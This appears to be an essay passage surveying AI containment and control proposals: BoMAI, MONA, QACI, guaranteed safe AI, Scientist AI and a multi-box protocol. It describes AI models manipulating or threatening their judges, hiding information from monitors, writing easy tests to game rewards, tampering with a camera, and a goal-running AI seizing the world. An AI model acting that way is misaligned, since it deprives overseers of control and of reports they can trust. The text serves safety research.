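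Cohen and colleagues propose repeated rounds of criticism. Operators ask the AI, BoMAI, for a solution, then take it outside and test it. If it fails, a better-informed team returns to try again. The team then has BoMAI argue as strongly as it can against its own latest idea, which should make the operators better judges of later ones. Cohen and colleagues argue that a wrong answer from an unambitious AI is not a catastrophe, so people can keep adjusting the procedure until it works, as they do with ordinary software.

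Wei Dai saw two problems with this. First, BoMAI chooses its criticism to be convincing as well, so the team needs a criticism of the criticism. Second, if every claim had ten plausible objections, five rounds would produce 100,000 lines of argument. Cohen suggested letting two copies of BoMAI argue against each other for opposite rewards. Wei Dai asked what the judge should do if one copy warned that the other was manipulating the judge and that reading further was dangerous. Cohen proposed that the judge stop reading and give the copy that raised the alarm a 25% chance of winning. But a copy that was manipulating the judge would then win 75% of the time even when its opponent caught it. Cohen fell back on assuming that it is easier to expose a manipulation than to carry one out, and neither of them knew how to test that safely.

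Wei Dai also worried that BoMAI would manipulate its judge, the human operator. Given long enough episodes and answers, he thought it more than 90% likely that the best way to earn reward would be something like hypnosis, or persuading the operator of a worldview in which the AI deserved full marks. The operator might then spread that worldview outside. BoMAI would not have intended this, but the ideas could still do lasting damage, and each time operators blocked one kind of manipulation, BoMAI would have another chance to find a harmful one. Cohen thought catastrophe unlikely when nothing in the design selects for outside effects. He suggested putting a second operator in the room to watch the first, whose only power would be to end the episode. This would make manipulation harder, but it depends on the second operator noticing it in time.

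Another reader thought that such precautions could make the room less safe. They argued that BoMAI is safe mainly because manipulating the operator is easier than breaking out, so an operator who was very hard to manipulate would give it more reason to try to break out. Cohen disagreed, arguing that a secure box removes any benefit from gaining power outside it, however hard the operator is to manipulate. He accepted that the design would not be safe without a secure box.

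The AI could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this a more serious concern than deception, but not extremely dangerous. BoMAI can affect the world only through what the operator does after leaving, so an operator who receives a threat can defeat it by doing nothing.

Cohen's original idea was to reward BoMAI for making the operator better informed. After reading BoMAI's answer, the operator would have to predict something chosen at random, such as whether a certain chemical blocks a certain protein. People outside would later check the prediction and base the reward on its accuracy. A crude scoring rule would encourage BoMAI to say that no chemical works, since most don't. BoMAI might also ignore a question about cancer and teach economics instead, if the operator knew less about that. The scheme rewards true information,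 but the reward depends on facts outside the room, so the scheme is safe only if BoMAI never comes to believe that its answers can change those facts.

### Would it be worth using?

Christiano also doubted that BoMAI would be competitive. Anyone with a model of the world good enough for BoMAI's theorems could use it to simulate a person and give that person a very long time to think, which he expected to be safer and more useful. BoMAI compares every possible sequence of actions, and 100 yes-or-no choices produce 2^100 sequences, or about 10^30. Christiano would have bet that a group of that many people could do at least as well with the same computation.

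Cohen answered that a practical version would use a more selective search and much rougher models, and could still far exceed human performance, since people manage with very rough models of one another. But the theorem does not cover that version, and Cohen agreed that designers would have to check whether each shortcut made the AI unsafe. Christiano argued more broadly that if an algorithm becomes safe only when it is too slow to use, the proof is little evidence about the safety of any system people would run.

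### A test of short horizons

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested a related idea on real systems, without a sealed room. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high reward later, so an AI can learn a plan whose early steps only make sense because of a later payoff. With MONA, only the reward for the current step counts. The AI can still learn useful long-term behaviour because that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how much the action will help later. The overseer must give this opinion without seeing what the action leads to.

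MONA partly avoids BoMAI's memory problem. BoMAI plans using beliefs about where its reward comes from, and those beliefs can be wrong. MONA's training procedure never passes later rewards back to earlier actions, whatever the AI believes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. They add that the AI might still pursue long-term aims from elsewhere, such as from a character its developers gave it.

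They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Programming.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. There were 649 training problems and 500 for evaluation. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward was high and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version had a lower measured reward and wrote better code. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds.
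- **Loan decisions.** The same model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the data, nationality matched the right decision every time, and the applicant's finances matched it 70% of the time. The ordinary version learned to pass on nationality in a form that the monitor missed, and scored higher than it could have done honestly. The MONA version did about as well as possible without that information. There were five seeds.
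- **A grid game.** An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could earn the reward twice if it first interfered with the camera. Ordinary training taught it to do so, and MONA did not.

In one loan experiment, the researchers rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, and the model given ordinary training still concealed it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject, so the monitor's penalty does not explain the concealment. The comparison between MONA and ordinary training still holds, because both versions began with the same tendency.

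MONA stopped working when the overseer's approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the summary earned approval according to how that decision turned out. The hidden information came back, because the AI had learned to influence the copy. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. BoMAI's judge has the same weakness, since a short horizon does not stop an AI from misleading whoever is rewarding it now.

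The method also makes the AI somewhat less capable. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They intended MONA for later systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

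*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the grid game to test an imperfect overseer. In the data released with the original study, a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and did the task properly in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so longer training could make it either more useful or more likely to cheat.

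## Human problem-solvers inside the program, the AI outside

BoMAI's judge is at risk because he or she reads whatever the AI writes. In a reverse box, the people who work out the AI's goal never receive anything from it. They would be emulations, or some rougher kind of model, and could spend centuries on the problem and use computers far more powerful than any that exist.

### A goal written as a definition

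In 2012 Christiano built a goal of this kind in three steps:

1. Record how a particular person responds to a range of inputs.
2. Define a model of that person as the simplest program that reproduces the recorded responses.
3. Describe an imaginary environment in which the model has access to vast computing power, and define utility, the quantity the AI tries to maximise, as whatever the model finally outputs.

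Researchers would carry out only the first step. The other two are definitions, and a definition can be exact even if nobody can work out what it refers to. For example, the 10^100th decimal digit of π is well defined, though nobody knows what it is. Similarly, an AI could form beliefs about what the model would output without running it, perhaps by watching people or asking them. A separate difficulty is that the simplest program that fits the record might not be the person.

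Christiano made the proposal partly because time was short. People facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He did not think anyone should run an AI with this goal, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The precision also made it easier for critics to say exactly what was wrong with it.

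A participant in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked the design because it takes few positions on meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. But the designers still have to decide whose mind to copy, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and each decision could change the answer. For example, one critic said that a model that never felt hungry might reason more clearly, but that people's sympathy for others depends partly on knowing what it is like to suffer. So although the design postpones many moral questions, its builders would settle some unintentionally.

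When Christiano's post appeared on LessWrong, one participant thought it superficial to hand the problem to an army of simulated people on hardware that did not exist. They compared it to building a city on the moon to work on global warming. Another answered that the AI could start on weak hardware, because it only needs to reason about what the program would probably return. A third agreed in principle but thought that in practice the AI might have to run the program, and might use up the universe to do it.

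The definition takes almost no effort to write down, but an AI that cannot compute its goal has to act on guesses about it, and someone must specify what counts as a good enough guess. The hope was that if people can roughly predict the outcome of the process, an AI as capable as they are can too. This assumes that the process works, and that it works for the reasons its designers have in mind.

### Can the AI influence the people who set its goal?

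Christiano's sealed program would probably return a single number rather than a written goal, and the AI would try to make that number as large as possible. The program takes no input, so it always returns the same number, but the people inside can make that number depend on the AI. Their final calculation could simulate the outside world, including the AI's own program, and score what happens. For example, it might return 0.9 if the AI would cure a disease and 0.4 if it would do nothing. The AI has not yet decided what to do, so its decision settles which number the program returns.

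One participant worried that the AI would influence more than this last calculation. The intended arrangement is *U* = *S*(*a*), where *a* is the AI's behaviour, *S* is the scoring rule that the people inside have chosen, and *U* is the utility. If the people predict the AI's behaviour before they choose the rule, the rule also depends on *a*. Suppose the AI could get at most 0.9 under a careful rule but would be certain to get 1 under a careless one. It would gain from being the kind of AI whose predicted behaviour leads them to choose the careless rule, even though no message enters the program. On reflection, the participant considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever the people inside were supposed to output.

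Another participant called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem" and replied that the program should take no input and should output its result without looking at how the AI will respond. The people inside should not run a model of the outer AI, for the same reason that they should not run any other dangerous AI. On this view, the worry calls for no precautions beyond those they would already need.

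The ban on input is easy to enforce, but the ban on modelling the AI is hard to enforce because anyone who drafts a goal for an AI has to predict roughly how the AI might misread or exploit it. A rough prediction probably gives the AI little influence, since the prediction would be similar for many different AIs, but a detailed simulation could give the AI a great deal of influence.

Christiano saw the separation as temporary. As other participants understood him, the people inside would eventually let the AI in, once they were powerful enough to do so safely, because this is how they would control it. This confused the participant who had proposed the blind output, who objected that the people inside only tell the AI where to find its goal and asked why they would let it in at all.

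The answer depended on the number. If the people inside write a scoring calculation and the program then runs it, the program has to refer to the outer AI somewhere, or the AI's actions could not affect the score. The participant who favoured blind output therefore required instead that the AI be able to affect the final value, but not the researchers while they are preparing its definition.

The participant who raised the original worry doubted that even this line was fixed. They thought Christiano saw it as a precaution that the researchers could change or drop once they understood enough theory. For example, the researchers might want to simulate part of the outer AI to see what it would do under several possible definitions. The other participant accepted the point.

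A fixed rule would have a serious drawback, because the researchers could never test a goal on the AI that was going to pursue it. It would also be hard to enforce from outside, since no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program amounts to a model of the AI. If the separation is only a precaution, its safety depends on the people inside correctly judging, without outside help, when they know enough to relax it. Christiano's version seems based on a more realistic view of what a seal can enforce, but it gives up part of the arrangement's appeal, which was that the people inside would never have to deal with a hostile superintelligence.

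The outer AI could also face this kind of influence. In the discussion of *an argument against indirect normativity*, one commenter pointed out that a distant agent could use blackmail to control an AI that considers other agents' predictions when making decisions. Nobody yet knew how to describe a stable arrangement in which agents have no incentive to blackmail. The commenter thought this problem affected such AIs whether or not their goals came from indirect normativity. If so, perfectly sealing off the researchers would still leave the outer AI open to pressure from elsewhere.

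### Running the program as the goal

In 2022 Tamsin Leake, who later founded the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, proposed giving the AI the goal of running the program, rather than maximising what the program returns, as in Christiano's design. Leake called such a program an insulated goal-program. One group would have to build a very intelligent AI whose only ultimate goal is to run a given program, and another would have to write a program that creates something valuable when it runs.

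The change removes much of the AI's reason to interfere. An AI that maximises a score gains if the people inside choose an easy scoring rule, but one that only has to run the program succeeds equally well however good or bad a constitution they write. If it altered the program, it would be running a different one, which would not count as success. Leake also expected the AI to have no reason to run long stretches of altered versions, since this would use computing power for no gain.

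Making the program fully deterministic would insulate it further. A deterministic program with a fixed starting state can unfold in only one way, so the AI has no choices to make about what happens inside. Leake would have liked to give the program one input, the state of the world before the AI changed it. That would let the people inside start from the real world, but the designers would have to fix the input before the AI could alter it. Determinism doesn't address the worry from 2012, because the people inside might still predict the AI. This hardly matters if they only live in the program, but the AI again has something to gain from their decision if they eventually send out a new goal for it.

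Leake suggested a set of parts from which to build the program:

- emulations of people, including alignment researchers, who could judge situations or continue their research;
- "elves", neural networks or other software that roughly represent human values or skills, for use if emulations are unavailable or too risky;
- shared virtual environments for them to work in, and others where people could live permanently;
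- program searches, which go through possible programs looking for ones that meet some condition;
- observers, which examine a simulated world and may edit it;
- a copy of much of the internet, or if possible a simulation of the Earth, from which to reconstruct particular people.

The simplest plan was to give a group of emulated researchers as much time as they needed to solve alignment. In another, elves would go through worlds found by a program search and keep the good ones, though Leake considered this quite vulnerable to worlds that contained hostile programs. In a third, elves would reconstruct people from the copy of the internet and leave the problem to them. In each case, more emulations or elves could watch from a level above and stop the plan if it went wrong.

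Leake saw an advantage in how many of these parts could be tested separately, as engineers test ordinary software. A team could check whether an elf agrees with people about simple cases long before anyone built the outer AI. But such tests would not show what a society of elves and emulations would do over a million years.

An AI whose only goal is to run a program has no reason to preserve anything else, and Leake expected it to convert everything that exists, including the Earth, into computers. People, or at least their values, would survive inside the program. If the program could use quantum computing, it might be able to simulate the Earth again. Leake openly accepted the loss of the physical world, and counted it as a benefit that once the AI had taken over everything, no other developer could release a destructive AI six months later.

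Many people plainly care about the physical world itself. One reader had never considered that they might, having always assumed that people would end up living as uploads in a universe turned into computers. Leake's bargain may be better than extinction, but it is much worse than most people's idea of a safe AI, and anyone who rejected it could not opt out.

### What would have to exist first

Another reader had once preferred a similar plan, and had studied decision theory for several years partly because of it, but had turned against the plan by 2022. The obvious goal-program uses an upload, and uploads will probably not exist before AGI does. If researchers did have a good imitation of a person, the reader thought they should put it to work directly. Many copies could consult one another to extend the range of situations in which their judgement was reliable. They could then guide an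 AI without anyone turning the world into computers.

The reader also thought that nobody knew how to build an AI that would be motivated to run the program, or to follow a goal that the program returned. Even the form of such a goal was unclear. The sealed researchers might send out a function that scores possible worlds, a rule for choosing actions or a description in English, and the outer AI would have to be built to accept whichever form they used.

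The reader was also unsure whether human reflection ends in a goal that a powerful AI could safely maximise. Reflection has no natural stopping point. It might produce only a series of better approximations, each reliable over a wider range of situations than the last. An AI could use these safely if it optimised mildly and stayed within the range where people could still judge the results. But it would have to optimise mildly from the beginning, which rules out an AI that turns the whole world into computers to run a program.

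A reply challenged one part of this, arguing that researchers do know, "to a 0th approximation", how to build an AI whose goal is to run a given program. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents, preferences can be about which programs the universe runs, so that goal can be stated almost directly. According to the reply, the theory can also express the goal of following whatever goal the program outputs. Following the output might be unnecessary if the program already contained a good world to live in, provided its inhabitants did not build a dangerous AI.

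This reply is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows what such a goal would mean, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody can build the AI, because writing down a preference in a theory does not give a real system that preference. Developers shape today's models mainly by training them on examples, and have no method for making an exact formula a model's only aim. The reply also does not address the first objection, because it assumes that people can write the program.

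### Asking a past person a different question

Leake's next proposal tries to avoid the need for an upload. In question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, the problem-solver is a real person on a day that is already over when the AI starts. The procedure is short:

1. A simple program generates a large file of random data, called the question, and sends it to the user's computer.
2. The user thinks for a day and then saves a second file, the answer.
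3. Only now does the main AI start. Its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question file had contained something else.

The real question can be meaningless because it only has to mark a place in history. In Leake's illustration it is a gigabyte long, or about 8 billion bits, so the chance that another random file of that length would match it is about 1 in 2^8,000,000,000. One critic complained that a single question and answer would teach the AI very little about how the user thinks. Leake replied that the files serve as coordinates, not training data. Once the AI has found the person, it can learn about them in other ways, such as asking them or scanning their brain.

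On the first imagined day, the question file asks what the AI's utility function should be, with blank space filling the rest of the gigabyte. The user doesn't have to solve the problem that day, because the answer can be a mathematical expression that refers to another imagined day, whose question file contains the notes made so far. The second day's user reads the notes, improves them and passes them on. The chain ends when a user writes down a finished goal. Every imagined user starts with the same memories, so all progress has to fit into the notes, but a gigabyte holds about a billion letters. Leake also considered longer intervals, several users working together, and branching chains in which fifty lines of thought are combined into one.

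Time seals the user off from the AI here, because the user answered before the AI existed and nothing it does can affect them. The AI could simulate the imagined days badly, but it would gain nothing, because its goal is the answer the user would really have given, and a biased simulation would not change that answer. Leake made an exception for the sort of indirect influence that worried people in 2012, in which the imagined users act on their own predictions of the AI.

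A long chain has many chances to go wrong. One critic imagined that, millions of days in, the user is hit by a truck or spills coffee on the keyboard, and the AI mistakes the resulting nonsense for mathematics. If each day had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the notes, the chance of getting through a million days safely would be about 37%. Leake suggested putting slightly different versions of each question to 1,000 imagined users and filtering out missing or garbled answers. That should deal with accidents like spilled coffee, but it does much less about a mistake that convinces most of the 1,000. Leake's only answer to the worry that strange ideas might spread through the chain was that it seemed unlikely.

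In Leake's illustration of how the AI might behave before it knows the answer, an early version "very carefully hacks the internet", takes over the world and turns large uninhabited areas into computers so that it can make better guesses about its goal. Another critic asked why anyone should expect the AI to be careful, since a method for making it careful would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Leake replied that the AI would know it had a goal it could not yet compute, and would guess that this goal probably counted heavily against causing damage.

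That is a reasonable hope if the AI's first guesses about people are good. But QACI defines only the AI's eventual goal, and leaves its conduct in the meantime to those guesses. One reader, who came to think the plan workable, worried instead that an AI so unsure of its goal might never act.

### Writing QACI as mathematics

In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson turn the procedure into formulas. They define everything in terms of computation because an AI that understands the world in its own way might interpret a word like "user" or "answer" differently from its designers. They model the universe as a program that produces a series of world-states, and then have to define what it means for a file to be in one of those states.

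The method uses two programs. A decoder splits a world-state into the file and everything else, and an encoder puts the two back together. In a tiny world of eight bits, 10110010, where the file is the first four bits, the decoder separates 1011 from 0010. If the imagined file is 0000, the encoder combines it with 0010 to give 00000010, the world as it would have been with a different question. A real decoder would have to find one computer's memory in a complete physical description of the universe.

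A decoder could be designed to appear to find any file anywhere, for instance by containing the whole file. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to decoders and encoders that are short and fast. A decoder that contained a gigabyte of random data would be at least 8 billion bits long and would get almost no weight. Leake and Persson also prefer imagined worlds that share more of their past with the real one.

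The formulas use two more files to help the AI work out where it is. People would create one before the question and the other between the question and the AI's launch. The files might contain the AI's code, a full explanation of QACI and a copy of Wikipedia. The question has to lie in the past of the second file. Every valid answer must also carry a signature, a string of bits that people outside the AI can produce but that should take too much computation for the AI to produce. For example, the signature could require a quantum computer while the AI is allowed only an ordinary one. QACI therefore needs some restriction on the AI's abilities, although its main protection is that the user's day is in the past.

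Finally, the formulas treat the answer as a mathematical function that scores each action the AI could take. They combine the scores from every plausible guess about where the files are, and the AI looks for the action with the highest combined score. A simple average would work, but Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would make it harder for one set of scores to threaten another.

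Earlier versions of QACI scored whole worlds instead of actions. When a critic later argued that a sound plan should work on easier problems first and not depend on a superintelligence, one of QACI's developers pointed to the switch to scoring actions. A weaker AI that scores actions could do something modest, such as print advice for people to read. Christiano had compared the same two options in *Indirect decision theory*. Scoring actions by what a person would think of them after long reflection lets the AI leave some hard questions about decision-making to that person. He was not sure this was a satisfactory substitute for scoring worlds, because the aim of bringing about good worlds might be what keeps the parts of a complex system working together.

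Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but some important ones are missing. They list what the signature function must do but don't supply one, and they are unsure how to combine the scores. Another critic asked whether a question about what someone would have answered has a definite answer. Leake replied that the formulas do define an answer, but it might be the wrong one, for example because they locate the file somewhere nobody intended.

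Leake's later post *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* addresses a problem that affects the whole approach. The AI has to start with some set of hypotheses about the user, and hostile ones could dominate its early guesses. The post's example is a chatbot that adds to a conversation, second by second, whatever it expects the user's past self would have written after long reflection. Leake proposed building the starting hypotheses from the user's own stated beliefs rather than from arbitrary programs, but described the formulas as mostly "pseudomath". One commenter asked what would happen if the user were unknowingly wrong about something important.

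### Where QACI stands

In *Orthogonal* (2023), Leake announced a new organisation of the same name. QACI was its main research agenda, and Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". In March 2026 Leake's profile still listed Leake as head of research there. The QACI specification is still only partly finished. QACI also depends on an outer AI that will pursue any formula it is given, and critics thought building that AI was the harder half of the work.

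The 2012 disagreement about rules and precautions has also come back. Some versions of QACI would let the imagined users ask for very large computations, which could include dangerous AIs. Leake suggested that the users might never use this ability, or might wait until they had proved each computation safe or had slowly built a trustworthy AI of their own. When asked what would stop them from using it sooner, Leake answered that nothing fundamentally would, and that the user has to be careful.

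Leake wrote that Orthogonal's strategy would save the world in at most half of possible futures, and perhaps in at most a tenth, but that it offered the best chance available.

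## An AI limited to judging what other systems propose

QACI would need a complete goal that a powerful AI could safely pursue. A gatekeeper only has to judge another system's proposals, so its designers can specify just a limit on the harm an action may do.

The checker in the encrypted box already judges proofs and other answers that a program can test. Actions in the world are harder to judge. Whether it is safe to shut down a power station depends on what would happen afterwards and on which outcomes people are willing to risk.

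### Guaranteed safe AI

A general form for such designs comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world-model, here a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain that description is;
- a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which establishes whether an output meets the specification according to the world-model, and gives a guarantee that other people can audit.

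Suppose an AI that balances an electricity grid proposes shutting down a power station for an hour, and the specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout. Demand could be anywhere from 30 to 40 gigawatts, and the engineers have no reliable probabilities for the levels in that range. According to the world-model, the chance of a blackout is one in ten million at 30 gigawatts but one in 100,000 at 40. The verifier has to use the worst case, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal. The AI could try again after arranging enough spare capacity to bring the worst case within the limit.

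Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour in the same way. The world-model would list a range of things people might do, and the guarantee would have to hold for all of them. Designers then wouldn't need an accurate model of the human mind, which would itself amount to an AGI. However, the gatekeeper would also block some harmless actions.

An untrusted AI can search for the proof that an action is safe, leaving the verifier only to check it. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, even one too long for anybody to read. If no proof is available, the verifier may calculate an upper limit on the chance of failure, or make an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to follow. They think strong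 guarantees need at least level 8, where the method also shows how much it has left unchecked.

They also require that an AI be able to satisfy the specification completely. An AI that only has to keep the risk of a blackout below a limit has no reason to go further once the risk is below it, whereas an AI that maximises a score can always gain from a more extreme action.

They argue that the mathematics is needed because tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison slightly favors their case, since a hostile AI, unlike a bridge, might search for gaps in its engineers' theory.

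A guarantee of this kind holds in the real world only as far as the world-model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the AI while it runs and disabling it if events contradict the model. But disabling the AI is not always safe. If it is driving a car on a motorway, for example, the designers must also supply a simpler backup controller that can bring the car to a halt.

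### Sealing the proposer as well

The framework requires that no output reach the world without the verifier's approval, but it does not specify how developers should build the proposing AI or whether they should box it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan for building such a system at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

In this plan, AI models help human experts write the world-model and the specification, and the experts audit both. Other models train a controller for a particular job, such as running a power grid, and search for a proof that it is safe. A typical specification would limit the chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The gatekeeper could check a controller in advance for every situation the world-model allows, or check its actions one at a time as it runs. If a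 check fails, a backup with stronger guarantees but worse performance takes over.

One commenter on an early draft counted three boxes in the plan: a shielded enclosure for the hardware, a restriction that lets the AI communicate only by writing plans in the language of the world-model, and a requirement that it prove each plan safe before anyone carries it out. The AI could be entirely hostile. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar restriction for the AI that searches for proofs. It would interact only with a theorem-proving program and learn only mathematics and computer science, an even narrower range of subjects than Hubinger's STEM AI would learn.

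The boxes make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An oracle's answer goes to a person and may persuade them, but here a program reads the plan first. The seal stops the AI from acting while it works, which a proof about its finished plan would not do. However, many plans may pass the same test, and the AI still chooses which one people carry out. A plan that passes could still cause any harm that the specification leaves out.

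Dalrymple's programme also accepted weaker guarantees than the framework recommends. A 2024 revision allowed level 7 verifiers, provided that they also search for the worst cases. These verifiers' estimates become correct only in the limit of unlimited computing. The theorem about BoMAI has the same limitation.

### A predictor without goals

A formal gatekeeper needs a world-model written in mathematics, and for many actions nobody can write one. A learned system could judge a much wider range of proposals, but people would have to trust it. If it had goals of its own, it might approve proposals that served those goals.

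Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning and a co-author of the framework, has proposed a judge that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One component produces theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail for an AI agent, it would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause various harms, and block the action if the risk exceeded the limit people had set.

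Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both help it reach the goal. A system that only estimates probabilities would have no such reason. They think today's training produces goals in two ways. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for answers that people like may learn to manipulate them. Unlike BoMAI, which still pursues reward, Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals.

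*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed design. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence. This design is meant to "train the AI within the box", so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

The first is that it treats human writing as a record of what people claimed. If a web page says that a drug is safe, the training data record that the page contains this claim and treat the drug's actual safety as a separate unknown. The Predictor learns to explain why people made their claims, so a user can ask whether the drug is safe instead of what people would say about it. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as established facts.

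The second is that the effects of the Predictor's answers never influence its training, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data. Developers must not reward it for the effects of its answers, or choose between two versions by how well their predictions turned out after release. They may still add later events to the training data for a future version.

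The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing, and blocks the action if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the chance of harm is 1% if the system does nothing. An action that raises the chance to 1.5% scores about 0.41 and passes, while one that raises it to 2% scores about 0.70 and is blocked. Because the measure is relative, an action that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million scores about 6.9 and is also blocked. That caution may be right when the harm is extinction but excessive when it is a broken window, so people would have to set the threshold with a particular harm in mind.

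### Can a system predict well without pursuing anything?

One objection is that accurate prediction is itself a goal. A good predictor has to decide which hypotheses to explore and which calculations to run. It could predict better if it had more computers or made the world simpler. To forecast what a skilled planner will do, it may also have to work out the plan itself.

Bengio and colleagues reply that forecasting a choice is different from making one. The Predictor can model a liar without lying, and it can predict the effects of its own answer without choosing the answer for those effects. Making the world easier to predict would not improve its training score, because the training data are already fixed. Any activity that needs a goal, such as designing an experiment, belongs in separate code that people can inspect and the guardrail can block.

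Some predictions affect what they predict. If the system announced a 5% chance that a bank would fail, depositors might stay calm and the figure would be right. If it announced 90%, they might withdraw their money and make that figure right. A system with preferences could choose the answer that led to the outcome it preferred. In Bengio's design, the separate code chooses between such answers by stated rules, so the choice isn't hidden inside the Predictor.

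This is a good answer to the worry that training would reward the Predictor for changing the world, but a less complete answer to the worry that a goal could arise by accident. Training selects networks that predict well, and one of them might contain a planner with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner could cause the harms they consider only by underestimating danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. They argue that very few of the possible Predictors would do this, and that nothing in training favors them.

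Their main theorem turns this into an inequality:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible Predictors are grouped by their training scores, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some over others. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in every group, and training multiplied the share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

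Those figures are only illustrative, and the theorem does not supply real ones. The argument that *R* is small is fairly strong for a harm that needs many coordinated errors. The argument that *C* is small is weaker because training, although it does not reward danger directly, may favour features that tend to come with it. A network that predicts human plans well probably contains some machinery for planning, and nobody knows how often training would produce one that also uses it for its own ends. Bengio and colleagues treat a small *C* as an assumption to test.

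They offer a partial way to catch a hidden planner. For hard questions, the system would list the statements its answer depends on, and the Predictor would give each a probability. A dishonest conclusion would then have to be consistent with many other stated beliefs to avoid a penalty in training. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that it never expresses in words.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. An honest Predictor may approve the release of a toxic chemical if the data contain no sign that it is toxic. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse either. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results.

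### Small risks over many approvals

A gatekeeper that accepts a small risk for each action must account for the number of actions. If each approved action independently carries a 0.01% chance of serious harm, the chance that 10,000 actions all go well is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one serious harm. An agent that acted once a second would take 10,000 actions in less than three hours.

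To keep the total risk below 1%, each approval would need to carry a risk of about one in a million. If the gatekeeper's mistakes share a cause, the total risk can be lower than if they were independent, because most of them may occur together. But a hostile proposer would look for actions that the gatekeeper wrongly approves, so an error rate measured on ordinary proposals would greatly understate the risk.

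A relative threshold can fail in a similar way. Suppose each action multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5, which a threshold of 0.5 allows, and the guardrail compares each action with the risk left by the one before. Ten such actions would raise a 1% risk to about 37%, although the guardrail would have blocked a single action that raised it that much.

The remedy is to limit the total risk over a whole period of operation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed time, after which it must pass again or switch to a safe mode. Their calculation for such a period has the same form as the one above. If the world-model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A limit on the whole period prevents the risks of many small approvals from adding up unnoticed,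 but it requires predicting much further ahead.

### Sealed AIs that check one another

People may be unable to judge an AI's proposals at all if it is far more capable than they are. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes that other sealed AIs judge them instead. Several very different superintelligences are kept in separate boxes and cannot communicate with people or directly with each other. They share only a document submission system controlled by automatic rules.

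Each AI may ask to modify itself, and may submit an argument that it is now aligned, meaning its aims are safe for people. Outside monitors attach a description of its hardware and software. The other AIs vote on whether the argument is valid, without seeing one another's votes. They also vote on modification requests and on reports of hidden messages. An AI gains reputation for correct votes and loses it for wrong ones, and the system destroys any AI found to have hidden a message. An AI leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation AIs have accepted its argument.

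Since nobody outside the system decides which votes are correct, the protocol looks for the largest group of AIs that usually agree and treats that group's majority vote as the truth. Negozio compares this to students who claim that a flat tire made them miss an exam. If a teacher asks each of them separately which tire was flat, their answers will match if the story is true, but probably won't if they made it up.

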